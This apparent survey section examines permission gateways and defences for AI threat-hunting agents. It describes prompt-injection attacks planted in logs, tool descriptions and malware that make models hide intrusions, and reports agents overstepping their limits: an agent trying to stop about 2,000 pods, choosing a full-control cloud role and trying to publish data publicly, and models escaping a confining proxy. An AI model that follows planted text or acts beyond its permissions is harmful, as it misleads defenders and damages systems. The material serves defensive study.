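- The action is within the caller's permissions and remaining budget, and does not complete a prohibited combination of actions.
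- The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
- If the action could do serious damage, a person has approved that exact action.
- The gateway can record the action in its log.
- The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

At each delegation, the sub-agent gets only the permissions that its parent and its own role have in common. It also inherits all of its parent's prohibitions.

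Each resource has a rating from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could cause. An agent with a budget of 0.8 that has already used 0.3 can reach resources rated up to 0.5. If its sub-agent started with the full 0.8, it could reach resources that the agent no longer can, so the sub-agent must inherit the 0.3 already used. Muruaga proves that under this rule, no sub-agent can reach a resource that its parent could not. The two can still have the same access, so the theorem does not guarantee that a sub-agent has only what it needs.

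The theorem covers a single chain of delegation. If an agent has two sub-agents, each could spend the remaining budget of 0.5 unless they share one account. Wei and Xiong prove that a shared limit holds if the system reserves part of the budget in one indivisible step before each action. Otherwise, both sub-agents could check the balance before either had spent anything, and together exceed the limit.

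Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues that Muruaga discusses, restricts how one agent's policy can change. It uses a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to determine whether a change narrows or widens access. Narrower policies take effect automatically, while wider ones need explicit approval. For example, cutting a search limit from 30 days to seven narrows access. Changing "finance, 30 days" to "finance and personnel, seven days" widens it, because the agent could now read yesterday's personnel records.

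This prevents planted text from gradually expanding an agent's access without approval, but someone would have to approve each step of a hunt that needs wider access. It also does not correct a policy that was too broad from the start.

### When two permitted calls leak data

A hunting agent may need to read a customer's record to find out what an intruder saw. It may also need to post to an outside address, for example to ask a malware-checking service about a suspicious link. A gateway that checks each call separately allows both. The composition problem is that the agent can then leak the record by posting it to the outside address, without making a forbidden call.

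One remedy is a policy over the agent's history, such as Schneider's ban on sending after reading. Muruaga uses a list of pairs of actions that may not both occur in a session, in either order. Longer prohibited sequences catch indirect leaks, such as reading a record, copying it to an internal file and then sending the file. Muruaga proves that no series of allowed calls can cause a prohibited outcome if

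- each such outcome requires some pair of actions;
- the list includes at least one required pair for every outcome and stays fixed during the session;
- the gateway handles requests one at a time.

The proof is short, because the gateway would have refused the second action in the pair. Making the list of pairs complete is harder. No simulated data thefts succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when Muruaga removed a single pair from it. The history also covers only one session, so an agent could save a record in one session and post it in the next.

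A history rule blocks a lot of legitimate work, because once the agent has read any customer record, it cannot ask the malware service about any link. Muruaga's design lets a declared task override a prohibited pair, but the guarantee then no longer covers that pair.

Information-flow tracking instead follows where data came from. The simplest version gives each session a label that rises to match the most sensitive data the agent has read. After reading a customer record, the agent cannot send anything outside, so this version blocks about as much legitimate work as the history rule. In a simulation by Muruaga, this approach let through 1.7% of the data thefts, whereas the list of pairs had blocked them all. The simulation used a simplified version of the label-tracking system, so the full system might do better.

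More detailed tracking labels each value separately, so the gateway can let the link out while blocking the customer's name. Language models make this difficult because, after a model has read both and written a paragraph, nobody can reliably tell which words depend on the customer's record. The gateway then has to give the whole paragraph the stricter label, which may block a harmless message.

CaMeL, another system Muruaga discusses, reduces this problem by separating the steps of a task from the data they handle. But in a hunt, the next step usually depends on what the last search found. Labels also have to stay with data when it moves between systems. If the agent saves a record on a file server that does not store labels, the record loses its restriction.

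Wei and Xiong propose rules about an action's effects in the world. Such a rule could let the agent send suspicious links to the malware service and send customers their own data, but forbid it to send customer data to anyone else. These rules also require labels, and an accurate description of what each tool does. A tool that opens web pages, for example, can't be described as read-only, because the requested address can carry customer data out, just as a domain lookup can. Wei and Xiong prove that their checks work if the descriptions are true, but they have not measured how well the approach works in practice. Someone has to write the descriptions and review them whenever a tool changes, and the gateway has to refuse any tool without one.

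The following table shows what each remedy would do in four cases after the agent has read a customer's record, provided the labels and tool descriptions are correct.

| Remedy | Post the record to a stranger | Ask the malware service about a link | Send the customer their own data | Save the record and post it in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each call | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
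| Policy over the session's history | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| One label per session | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if the file keeps its label |
| A label on each value | Refuses | Allows if the model has not mixed the link with the record | Refuses | Refuses if the file keeps its label |
| Rules about effects, with labels on values | Refuses | Allows if the model has not mixed the link with the record | Allows | Refuses if the file keeps its label |

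The first and last columns are leaks, and the middle two are legitimate work. For most organisations, a history rule is probably the most practical starting point, because it doesn't need labels or detailed tool descriptions. A split like the one Podala Narasimha suggests can reduce the rule's drawbacks. One agent reads customer records, and another checks links without seeing the records or any free text from the first agent.

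Muruaga measured how the whole design, including approvals and the check against the declared task, affected agents' task completion rate. The rate was 13.9 percentage points lower than without the design, or 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could grant the required approvals.

### What no proof covers

These theorems prove limits on what an agent can do, and a gateway that refused every request would satisfy all of them. Schneider cites this extreme case to warn about policies that are stricter than necessary. Such a proof therefore cannot show that an agent has enough access to find an intruder.

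A proof also cannot show that a gateway's limits are strict enough. If the data owner allows access to payroll records by mistake, Millstone and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that agents stay within the limits the owner set, so they could still access payroll. Software can find rules that contradict each other or have no effect, but it cannot determine what the owner meant to allow.

An agent given only the access its plan requires may still have more access than the task needs. Wei and Xiong compare two plans for writing the same report from confidential records. One does all the work on the organisation's own computers, and the other sends the records to an outside analysis service. A policy could grant only the access the second plan needs and still allow an unnecessary disclosure, because the first plan would have produced the report without sending the records out.

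An allowed action can still be unwise. Muruaga explicitly leaves that judgment outside the design, and Wu and colleagues warn that their checks do not establish that the evidence for an action is true or that its outcome will be correct. In the hunt for stolen administrator passwords, a request to lock Okafor's account could meet every condition and still lock out the real Okafor, who might be working to remove the intruder.

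## Experiments on gateways and on agents that read hostile text

Experiments can show whether a gateway leaves an agent enough access to do its job, which proofs cannot. In a test on simulated business software, a gateway cut the share of trials with a disclosure or a forbidden change from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Experiments on security agents are less encouraging. When researchers planted text in logs and made it imitate the logs' format, an unprotected model left out or played down the attack in 96% of its summaries. A gateway would not have stopped this, because the model was supposed to write summaries.

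### What a test has to measure

A test of a gateway should measure how many attacks succeed, how much legitimate work the agent still completes, and how much time or money the gateway adds. Suppose a SOC tries four arrangements on 100 attacks and 100 ordinary hunts, with these invented results:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeed | Hunts completed | Time added to each request |
|---|---|---|---|
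| No gateway | 40 | 90 | None |
| Gateway that refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0.01 seconds |
| Person who checks every request | 1 | 88 | 20 minutes |
| Gateway with fixed rules | 2 | 80 | 0.01 seconds |

The gateway with fixed rules is the sensible choice for most hunts, even though it doesn't come first in any column. A SOC that counted only successful attacks would choose the gateway that refuses everything. If it also counted completed hunts, it would probably have a person approve requests, but a hunt with 50 requests would then spend more than 16 hours waiting.

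Counting completed tasks can also be misleading, because an agent may complete a task by reading or changing something it shouldn't. Some tests therefore keep a separate count of the tasks that agents complete safely.

### Fewer leaks and less finished work

Millstone and colleagues tested Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, their design in which an agent's policy can only narrow the data owner's policy. They built simulated versions of Jira, which tracks work on projects, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini attempted 71 tasks, three times each. In the main comparison, all the agents had six written rules about handling data, and the researchers ran every task with and without the gateway.

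| Share of trials | Written rules only | Written rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these three failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed allowed work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

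The raw fall of 57 percentage points in failures depends heavily on a few large groups of similar tasks. When the researchers weighted each group equally, the fall was 41 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 55).

The near-zero failure rate is also partly due to the test's design. The same team wrote the tasks and the policy, and the gateway removes whatever the policy marks as protected. The test shows that the gateway applies its policy when real models make the requests, but it cannot show whether another organisation would mark the right data.

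The written rules mainly changed what agents put in their answers. The share of answers containing an exact protected value fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them. But protected data reached the agent almost as often with the rules (52.1%) as without them (55.1%). If a hunting agent runs on an outside company's model, leaving protected data out of the final answer doesn't keep it from that company, which has already received it.

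Checking the answers with a second model had the same weakness. In a separate comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this approach still failed in 58.6% of trials and needed 930 extra model calls.

Most of the drop in completed tasks probably came from work that the policy was meant to stop. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the gateway refused or held for approval, and they could account for up to 17 points of the 18-point drop. Only five tasks needed no intervention from the gateway. Agents completed 90% of the trials on those, but five tasks are too few to show how often a gateway would interfere with everyday work. The researchers also did not measure the delay that the gateway adds, although the gateway itself makes no model calls.

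Coarse rules protected much less. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gateway that controlled only which records the agent could use prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields from those records raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking passwords and similar patterns in free text raised it to 100%. As these controls were added, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.1% to 66.2%. A SOC gateway that only decides which tables an agent may search is therefore likely to let sensitive fields through.

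### Letting a model write the permissions

People wrote the policies in that test. Two other systems have a language model write them, which would save a SOC a lot of work if the policies are accurate.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts MCP servers, which often run with all the rights of the computer's user. It gives each server a list of permissions, such as reading files or connecting to certain websites, and runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. AgentBound limits what a tool can reach, whereas a gateway limits which requests an agent can send to the tool.

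Language models read the code of 296 popular servers and wrote a permission list for each. The researchers sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. The published percentages imply that this figure is based on verdicts from 21 developers, of whom 17 accepted the list and four rejected it. Four other developers were still discussing their lists, and 71 had not replied.

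The researchers also wrote permission lists by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 787 of 816 individual permissions (96.4%), and the whole list matched for 28 of the 48 servers. The percentage makes the generated lists look better than they are, because most servers need only a few of the 17 possible permissions and many of the others are easy to rule out, such as microphone access for a weather service.

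The type of error matters because a missing permission can break a tool, while an extra one gives it access it doesn't need. The paper counts 23 of the 29 errors as missing permissions, but its reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 would mean that extra permissions were more common.

AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections, and some of the attacks in a ninth. In the other five, the attack stayed within the server's permissions or targeted only the model. One server's description, for example, included an instruction to redirect payments that the agent made through a different, permitted tool. In a threat hunt, AgentBound could stop a SIEM search tool from sending results to an unknown website, but it could not stop the agent from using that tool to search too many people's records.

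Servers took only about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks agents could complete under the generated permissions.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, had a language model write rules for the agent's tool calls. The model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as results come in, and any change that widens access needs approval. They tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and office work while some tool results contain planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

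Those figures are now mostly outdated because the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. With newer models, there may be fewer successful attacks on this benchmark for such a defence to prevent.

In the main tests, the system automatically approved every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. The review took little effort because only 6% of policy changes needed approval. That share could well be higher in a threat hunt, which often requires wider access as it proceeds.

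Neither AgentBound nor Progent tracks data after a permitted call returns it. Other systems do, and a simplified one stopped nearly all data thefts in Muruaga's simulation. However, Shi and colleagues describe drawbacks in two of these systems, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how much work the agent completes, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance.

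### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is a weak test, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. Millstone and colleagues therefore used Claude Opus 4.7 as an attacker in 20 of their tasks and let it rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs (75%) against agents with only the written rules, and in 2 of 227 (0.9%) against agents behind the gateway. The attacker had no information about the gateway's policy or code, and did not try to break the gateway's software with malformed requests.

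Shi and colleagues gave their attackers more knowledge. Some of the planted text urged the model that updates Progent's policy to permit the tools the attack needed. The researchers also used an automated system that adapts its attacks. Attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before, even when every policy change was approved automatically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless warns that hostile text in tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen Progent's limits. The approval step prevents this only if the approver is careful.

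The tests of AgentBound used a fixed set of attacks. In all three cases, the team that built the system also tested it. Such teams know their system well enough to design difficult attacks, but they may overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in design, and they have an interest in good results.

### Text that attackers write into logs

A hunting agent routinely reads text written by attackers, whereas an office agent may read a hostile email only occasionally. Logs store text from failed logins, web requests and DNS lookups, so an attacker can plant instructions in them without first breaking in.

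In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how hostile text affects a model that reads logs. For each test they generated 200 artificial records, 120 of which showed attacks such as password guessing or data hidden in DNS lookups. They added hostile text to one field in each of the 120 attack records. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then labelled the records, summarised them or recommended a response.

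Neither direct orders to ignore earlier instructions nor orders disguised as encoded data ever made the model label an attack as harmless. These failed attempts are a useful control because they show that the model could recognise all 120 attacks when the added text had no effect.

Two subtler kinds of text worked. One was written as if it had the authority of the defenders' own staff, and the other imitated the log's format and added a finished verdict. The table shows the task on which each did the most damage.

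| Defence | False authority: attacks labelled harmless | Imitated format: summaries that hid or played down the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% |
| Marking, plus a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% |

No defence was best in both columns. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers gave worse labels than marking the fields alone. The researchers explain that the model has already read the false claim by the time it chooses an answer.

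The misleading summaries would also be hard to detect automatically. When text that imitated the log's format misled the undefended model, the model usually omitted the attack or softened its description. It hardly ever called an attack harmless outright, so a program that looked only for explicit verdicts would have missed nearly every case. When the model had to recommend a response, the two kinds of text led it to advise against action on 34% and 39% of attacks. Marking and filtering reduced these rates to 21% and 8%.

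The percentages are a poor guide to current models because GPT-4o mini is old and small. The attackers also did not adapt, and the model could not look anything up. An agent with search tools might find a second record that contradicts the planted text, but it might also find more planted text. The published results leave out how often the model raised false alarms on the 80 harmless records, so the defences may have made it flag harmless records too often.

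Crude orders have also failed outside the laboratory. According to *ALIBI* (2026), Check Point Research documented a 2025 malware sample containing orders for AI analysers, which the model recognised and refused. ALIBI's own attack instead uses text inside the malicious file that describes the file as legitimate security software and gives innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The model follows its own instructions and reasons coherently but still reaches the wrong verdict. A phrase filter would struggle to catch this text because a genuine security product could contain something similar.

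### Agents that act on what they read

A wrong verdict does more immediate damage when the agent can also act on it. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated incidents in which a phishing email led to stolen passwords and then stolen data. The models could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 incidents, all of which contained hostile text.

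| Model | Incidents in which the agent acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Violation rate for planted text that fitted the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 20% |

The last column counts cases in which an agent used a detail found only in the planted text. Agents did this at most 7% of the time when the text gave obvious orders. The measure is crude, because it counts as a violation an agent's search for a planted domain name to check whether it was real, and it misses cases in which the text persuaded an agent to do nothing.

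Wrong actions were much more common than violations, so hostile text may not have been the main problem. Barnes did not run the incidents without the hostile text, so its effect is hard to separate from other causes of error. However, the agents often acted in haste, having fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their containment actions.

A gateway could enforce that check by refusing to isolate a machine until the agent has fetched trusted evidence about it. In these incidents, such a rule would have delayed about half of all actions, including some correct ones. Barnes did not test this or any other defence.

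In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their tool sends requests that cause errors in a system, so that text from the requests ends up in the system's logs. The text suggests a false cause and a plausible repair that would weaken the system, such as installing an older program with a known security hole. The tool adapts the text to each target and needs no inside knowledge. The attack worked on agents that used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and could evade prompt-injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta.

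The team's own defence, AIOpsShield, removes user-written text from telemetry before the agent reads it. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at normal repairs. This works because an engineer can usually repair a server without knowing what a user typed. A threat hunter often needs that text, so removing it could remove evidence. Replacing it with consistent labels, as a gateway can do with user names, would still let the agent link records but would hide any clue in the wording.

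### What screening costs

Another defence has a language model screen each piece of text before the agent reads it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a screen for a SOC agent, with a second check on the agent's answers. In tests, the screen caught 94.5% of 200 hostile log entries and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless ones. The same model without the screening software caught 25% of the hostile entries.

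The screen raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single computer. At that rate, 1,000 entries would take almost four hours to process one after another, compared with about five minutes without it. Using a smaller model to decide which entries needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but this caught only 58% of the hostile entries. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but harmless entries would still need three model calls each.

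The 94.5% figure probably overstates how well the screen would protect a hunt. The hostile text came from public collections of harmful requests, which researchers use to test whether chatbots will refuse them. Such requests look out of place in a log, whereas an intruder would try to write text that looks normal there. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

The agent never sees an entry that the screen blocks, so an intruder could hide evidence by adding text that the screen is sure to block. To prevent this, the screen would need to report each blocked entry to an analyst.

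Koutidis and colleagues also restricted the agent to a short list of responses, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user account, and an ordinary program wrote the command. In a live test with 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Four times it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling an account, and once it proposed stopping a program but chose the wrong target.

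The researchers conclude that their design limited the effects of both kinds of error. But all 41 actions were waiting for manual approval and none went ahead, so the test doesn't show what the design would have stopped without human review. A restricted list also allows serious mistakes, since blocking the wrong address can cut off customers or staff.

### A false "nothing found"

In the hunt for stolen administrator passwords, suppose the intruder's program on the finance laptop carries a description that presents it as the IT department's support tool. The agent reads this and believes it. What a gateway can do depends on what the agent does next:

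| The agent's next step | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|
| Sends finance records to an outside address | Refuse the request |
| Asks to disable the account of an analyst who is investigating the laptop | Hold the request for a person, who may still approve it |
| Skips the search that would have traced the program | Nothing, because it receives no request |
| Reports that the 14 logins were routine support work | Nothing, because the agent is allowed to write reports |

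Tests of gateways mostly leave out the last two cases. For example, Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it, and that even a person could not tell. An intruder who writes entries into a log is in much the same position. We can therefore learn very little from the success rates of around 1% in gateway tests about how often hostile text would make a hunt miss an intruder.

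Human review would catch only some of these errors, as Bono's phishing trial showed. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support its verdict whenever it judges activity harmless. An ordinary script could then check whether outsiders can write to those fields. If the only evidence that the program is a support tool is its own description of itself, the case should go to an analyst. A SOC could also run the investigation twice, with and without the attacker-written text, and examine every case where the verdict changes. The second run would roughly double the cost. None of these experiments tested either check.

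Good records also make a false conclusion easier to correct. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that split the diagnosis of IT faults into four logged stages, which made it possible to find the failed stage and rerun the work from there. In the password hunt, an analyst who later learned the truth about the support tool could restart from the point where the agent dismissed the laptop.

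A SOC could measure how often misleading text causes its agent to miss signs of an intrusion. It could plant harmless traces of a simulated intrusion on its own network, add misleading text to half of them, and compare how many of each half the agent reports.

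## Gateways in use: scans, incidents and official advice

Many connections between AI agents and other systems don't check who is calling, which is the most basic control in the published designs. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet, about 41% of which let anyone use their tools without a password, key or token. A gateway can add the missing check, but it also stores the keys to many systems in one place. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to AI models, and stole keys from the computers that installed them.

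### What scans of MCP servers found

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, and found 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 answered correctly. Raw counts from search engines can therefore be several times too high.

Of the working servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Anyone who steals a fixed token or key can use it until the owner replaces it.

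The researchers examined a random selection of the 41% without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to hold anything sensitive, but one was a company's customer database, meant only for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Servers with OAuth had flaws too, with at least one in each of the 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested. In 115 of them, a flaw involved how new programs register with the server, a step that attackers can misuse to gain access in an employee's name. But these 119 are only 5% of the servers with OAuth, and the researchers had to leave out 316 others because strict company access controls blocked the test, so the sample probably excludes the best-protected servers.

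Other scans used different samples and got very different results. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six online directories over 14 days and found that more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value. Its security findings were about shared software dependencies and uneven maintenance. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) both measured authentication.

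| Scan | Where the servers came from | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two device search engines | 7,973 servers | 69.55% had no OAuth, including 40.55% with no authentication at all |
| Padilla | Eleven sources, including code sites, directories and device search engines | 414 servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | Two public directories | 179 addresses | 94.6% of servers on commercial hosting platforms required OAuth at a gateway |

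Padilla's figure of 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, which can include servers protected by a fixed key, so the share open to everyone may be lower. The last row covers only servers on commercial platforms, where the platform can supply the login check. This suggests that servers are much more likely to have authentication when their developers don't have to build it.

Many of these servers are also short-lived. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. A company that lists its MCP servers once a quarter could miss many of them.

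These scans cannot show how well SOCs protect their own agents, because an MCP server for a SIEM should be inside the company's network, where an outside scan cannot reach it. But the customer database was also supposed to be internal, so a SOC should check from outside that its servers are unreachable.

### How attackers got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM passes requests from an organisation's programs to models from many AI companies. It controls access to models, while the gateways in the earlier designs control access to tools, but both may store keys for many services. Developers can run LiteLLM as a gateway or include it in their own programs. They install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public index of Python software.

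The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, so they did not have to break into any of these organisations. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build process.

The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that one of the two versions ran this code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The other ran it during installation, so it could steal secrets from a computer that never used LiteLLM.

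Accounts of the scale differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are the most reliable, because PyPI hosted the files and removed them. It received the first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, but according to the other two accounts, the files were already gone by then. FutureSearch counted downloads for only 46 minutes, which would explain its lower total. LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package over a period of more than five hours might be affected.

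Downloads may outnumber victims, since an automated build system may download the same package many times. Some victims may have installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them had version requirements that would have allowed a malicious version.

### One gateway, many keys

The LiteLLM attack shows the main danger of credential brokers. Suppose a SOC has ten agents that each need the SIEM, the email system and the staff directory. Without a broker, copies of the three keys may be on ten computers, and an intruder can steal them from whichever is easiest to break into. With a broker, the SOC has only one computer to protect, but malicious code on it can steal all three keys.

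A broker is probably still the better choice for most organisations, because one machine is easier to monitor than several and staff can replace its keys quickly. But it needs stronger protection than an ordinary server. Short-lived credentials help, as does controlling which software versions the gateway installs. LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect customers who used its official gateway image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of its components.

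PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", which means waiting a few days before installing a new version. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. A cooldown can also delay an urgent security fix, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that identifies updates that should not wait.

Server hosting is also concentrated. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found that 85.5% of the reachable servers in its sample were on Cloudflare's network. An outage or security failure there could affect many otherwise unrelated tools.

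A single checkpoint can also fail. In July 2026, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got past the proxy meant to confine them.

### An agent that nearly stopped 2,000 programs

An agent with too much access can do serious damage without any attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together on Kubernetes) during a long session inside Anthropic. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

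A gateway could have prevented this with a fixed rule, such as a limit of ten pods per request. The agent could get around that rule by sending 200 requests, so the gateway would also need an hourly limit. A better rule would let the agent stop only its user's jobs, which would protect everyone else's work even if the agent sent its requests slowly.

The same company reports two other near misses. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. A list of approved destinations would have blocked the attempt. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A gateway could have refused any role that wasn't on a short list of approved ones.

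In threat hunting, the equivalent of the first case would be an agent that finds suspicious logins on one machine and tries to disconnect every machine in the company. A limit on how many machines an agent can disconnect would be easy to write, but the SOC would have to decide in advance who could raise it during a real company-wide attack.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those in which a person approved the agent's actions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious. People chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. The rates apply only to flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm.

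### How carefully people approve requests

Many of the designs rely on a person to approve dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Each tester worked on a programming task in a test environment and had to approve the agent's commands. During the task, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check, which uses an AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

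The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because of this approval fatigue, each unnecessary request makes people less likely to give the next important one proper attention.

The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automatic check. They refused only six commands that the check had allowed. If every request had needed approval from both, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89% to 89.6%.

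These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own systems, because nothing the testers approved could cause real damage. Anthropic also benefits from showing that its product needs less supervision. Even so, the gap is so large that a SOC should not rely on a person who approves requests all day.

### Three ways to approve a day's requests

Suppose a hunting agent makes 200 requests a day and an analyst spends 30 seconds on each. The total is

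200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes,

or about a fifth of an eight-hour shift. Thirty seconds is enough to read a query, but rarely enough to find out whether the agent has a good reason for it.

If the gateway sends the analyst only the ten riskiest requests, the analyst can spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes. An automatic check of all 200 requests would take almost none of the analyst's time.

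| Arrangement | Analyst's time per day | Dangerous requests stopped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 100 minutes | 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment | Attention falls as requests accumulate |
| A person approves the ten riskiest requests | 50 minutes | Unknown | A dangerous request may look routine to the gateway |
| An AI classifier checks everything | Almost none | 89% in Anthropic's experiment | Nobody can predict every mistake it will make |

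The classifier's 89% figure is for clearly dangerous commands, and subtler ones may be harder to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, it still missed 7% of these attacks.

A separate test suggests that the check adds little when the model already resists an attack well. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hostile text, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. Without the check, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average.

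A SOC can combine all three kinds of control. Fixed rules should block actions that are never acceptable, an automatic check can examine the rest, and a person can review the few that would do serious damage. Anthropic similarly designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People may also review a plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Many may do so because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous, but they must at least have read it. An analyst could therefore approve a hunt's scope at the start, including the period, machines and types of record. The gateway would then hold only the requests that go beyond that scope.

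### What six cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The guidance illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios, so it is expert advice rather than a test of which controls work.

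The agencies' advice on privilege closely matches the gateway designs. They recommend that organisations:

- never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems;
- give each agent its own identity, and refuse any agent that is not on a trusted list;
- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done;
- check every request at a central point while the agent is running, instead of relying on a decision made when it started;
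- stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs.

By this standard, the 29% of servers with fixed keys in Zhou and colleagues' scan would fall short, as would the 41% without authentication.

The agencies want human approval only for actions with a high impact or serious consequences if they go wrong, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The organisation must decide which actions these are, because an agent left to decide might skip the approval. A person should always approve requests to delete logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

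The agencies' strictest advice is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

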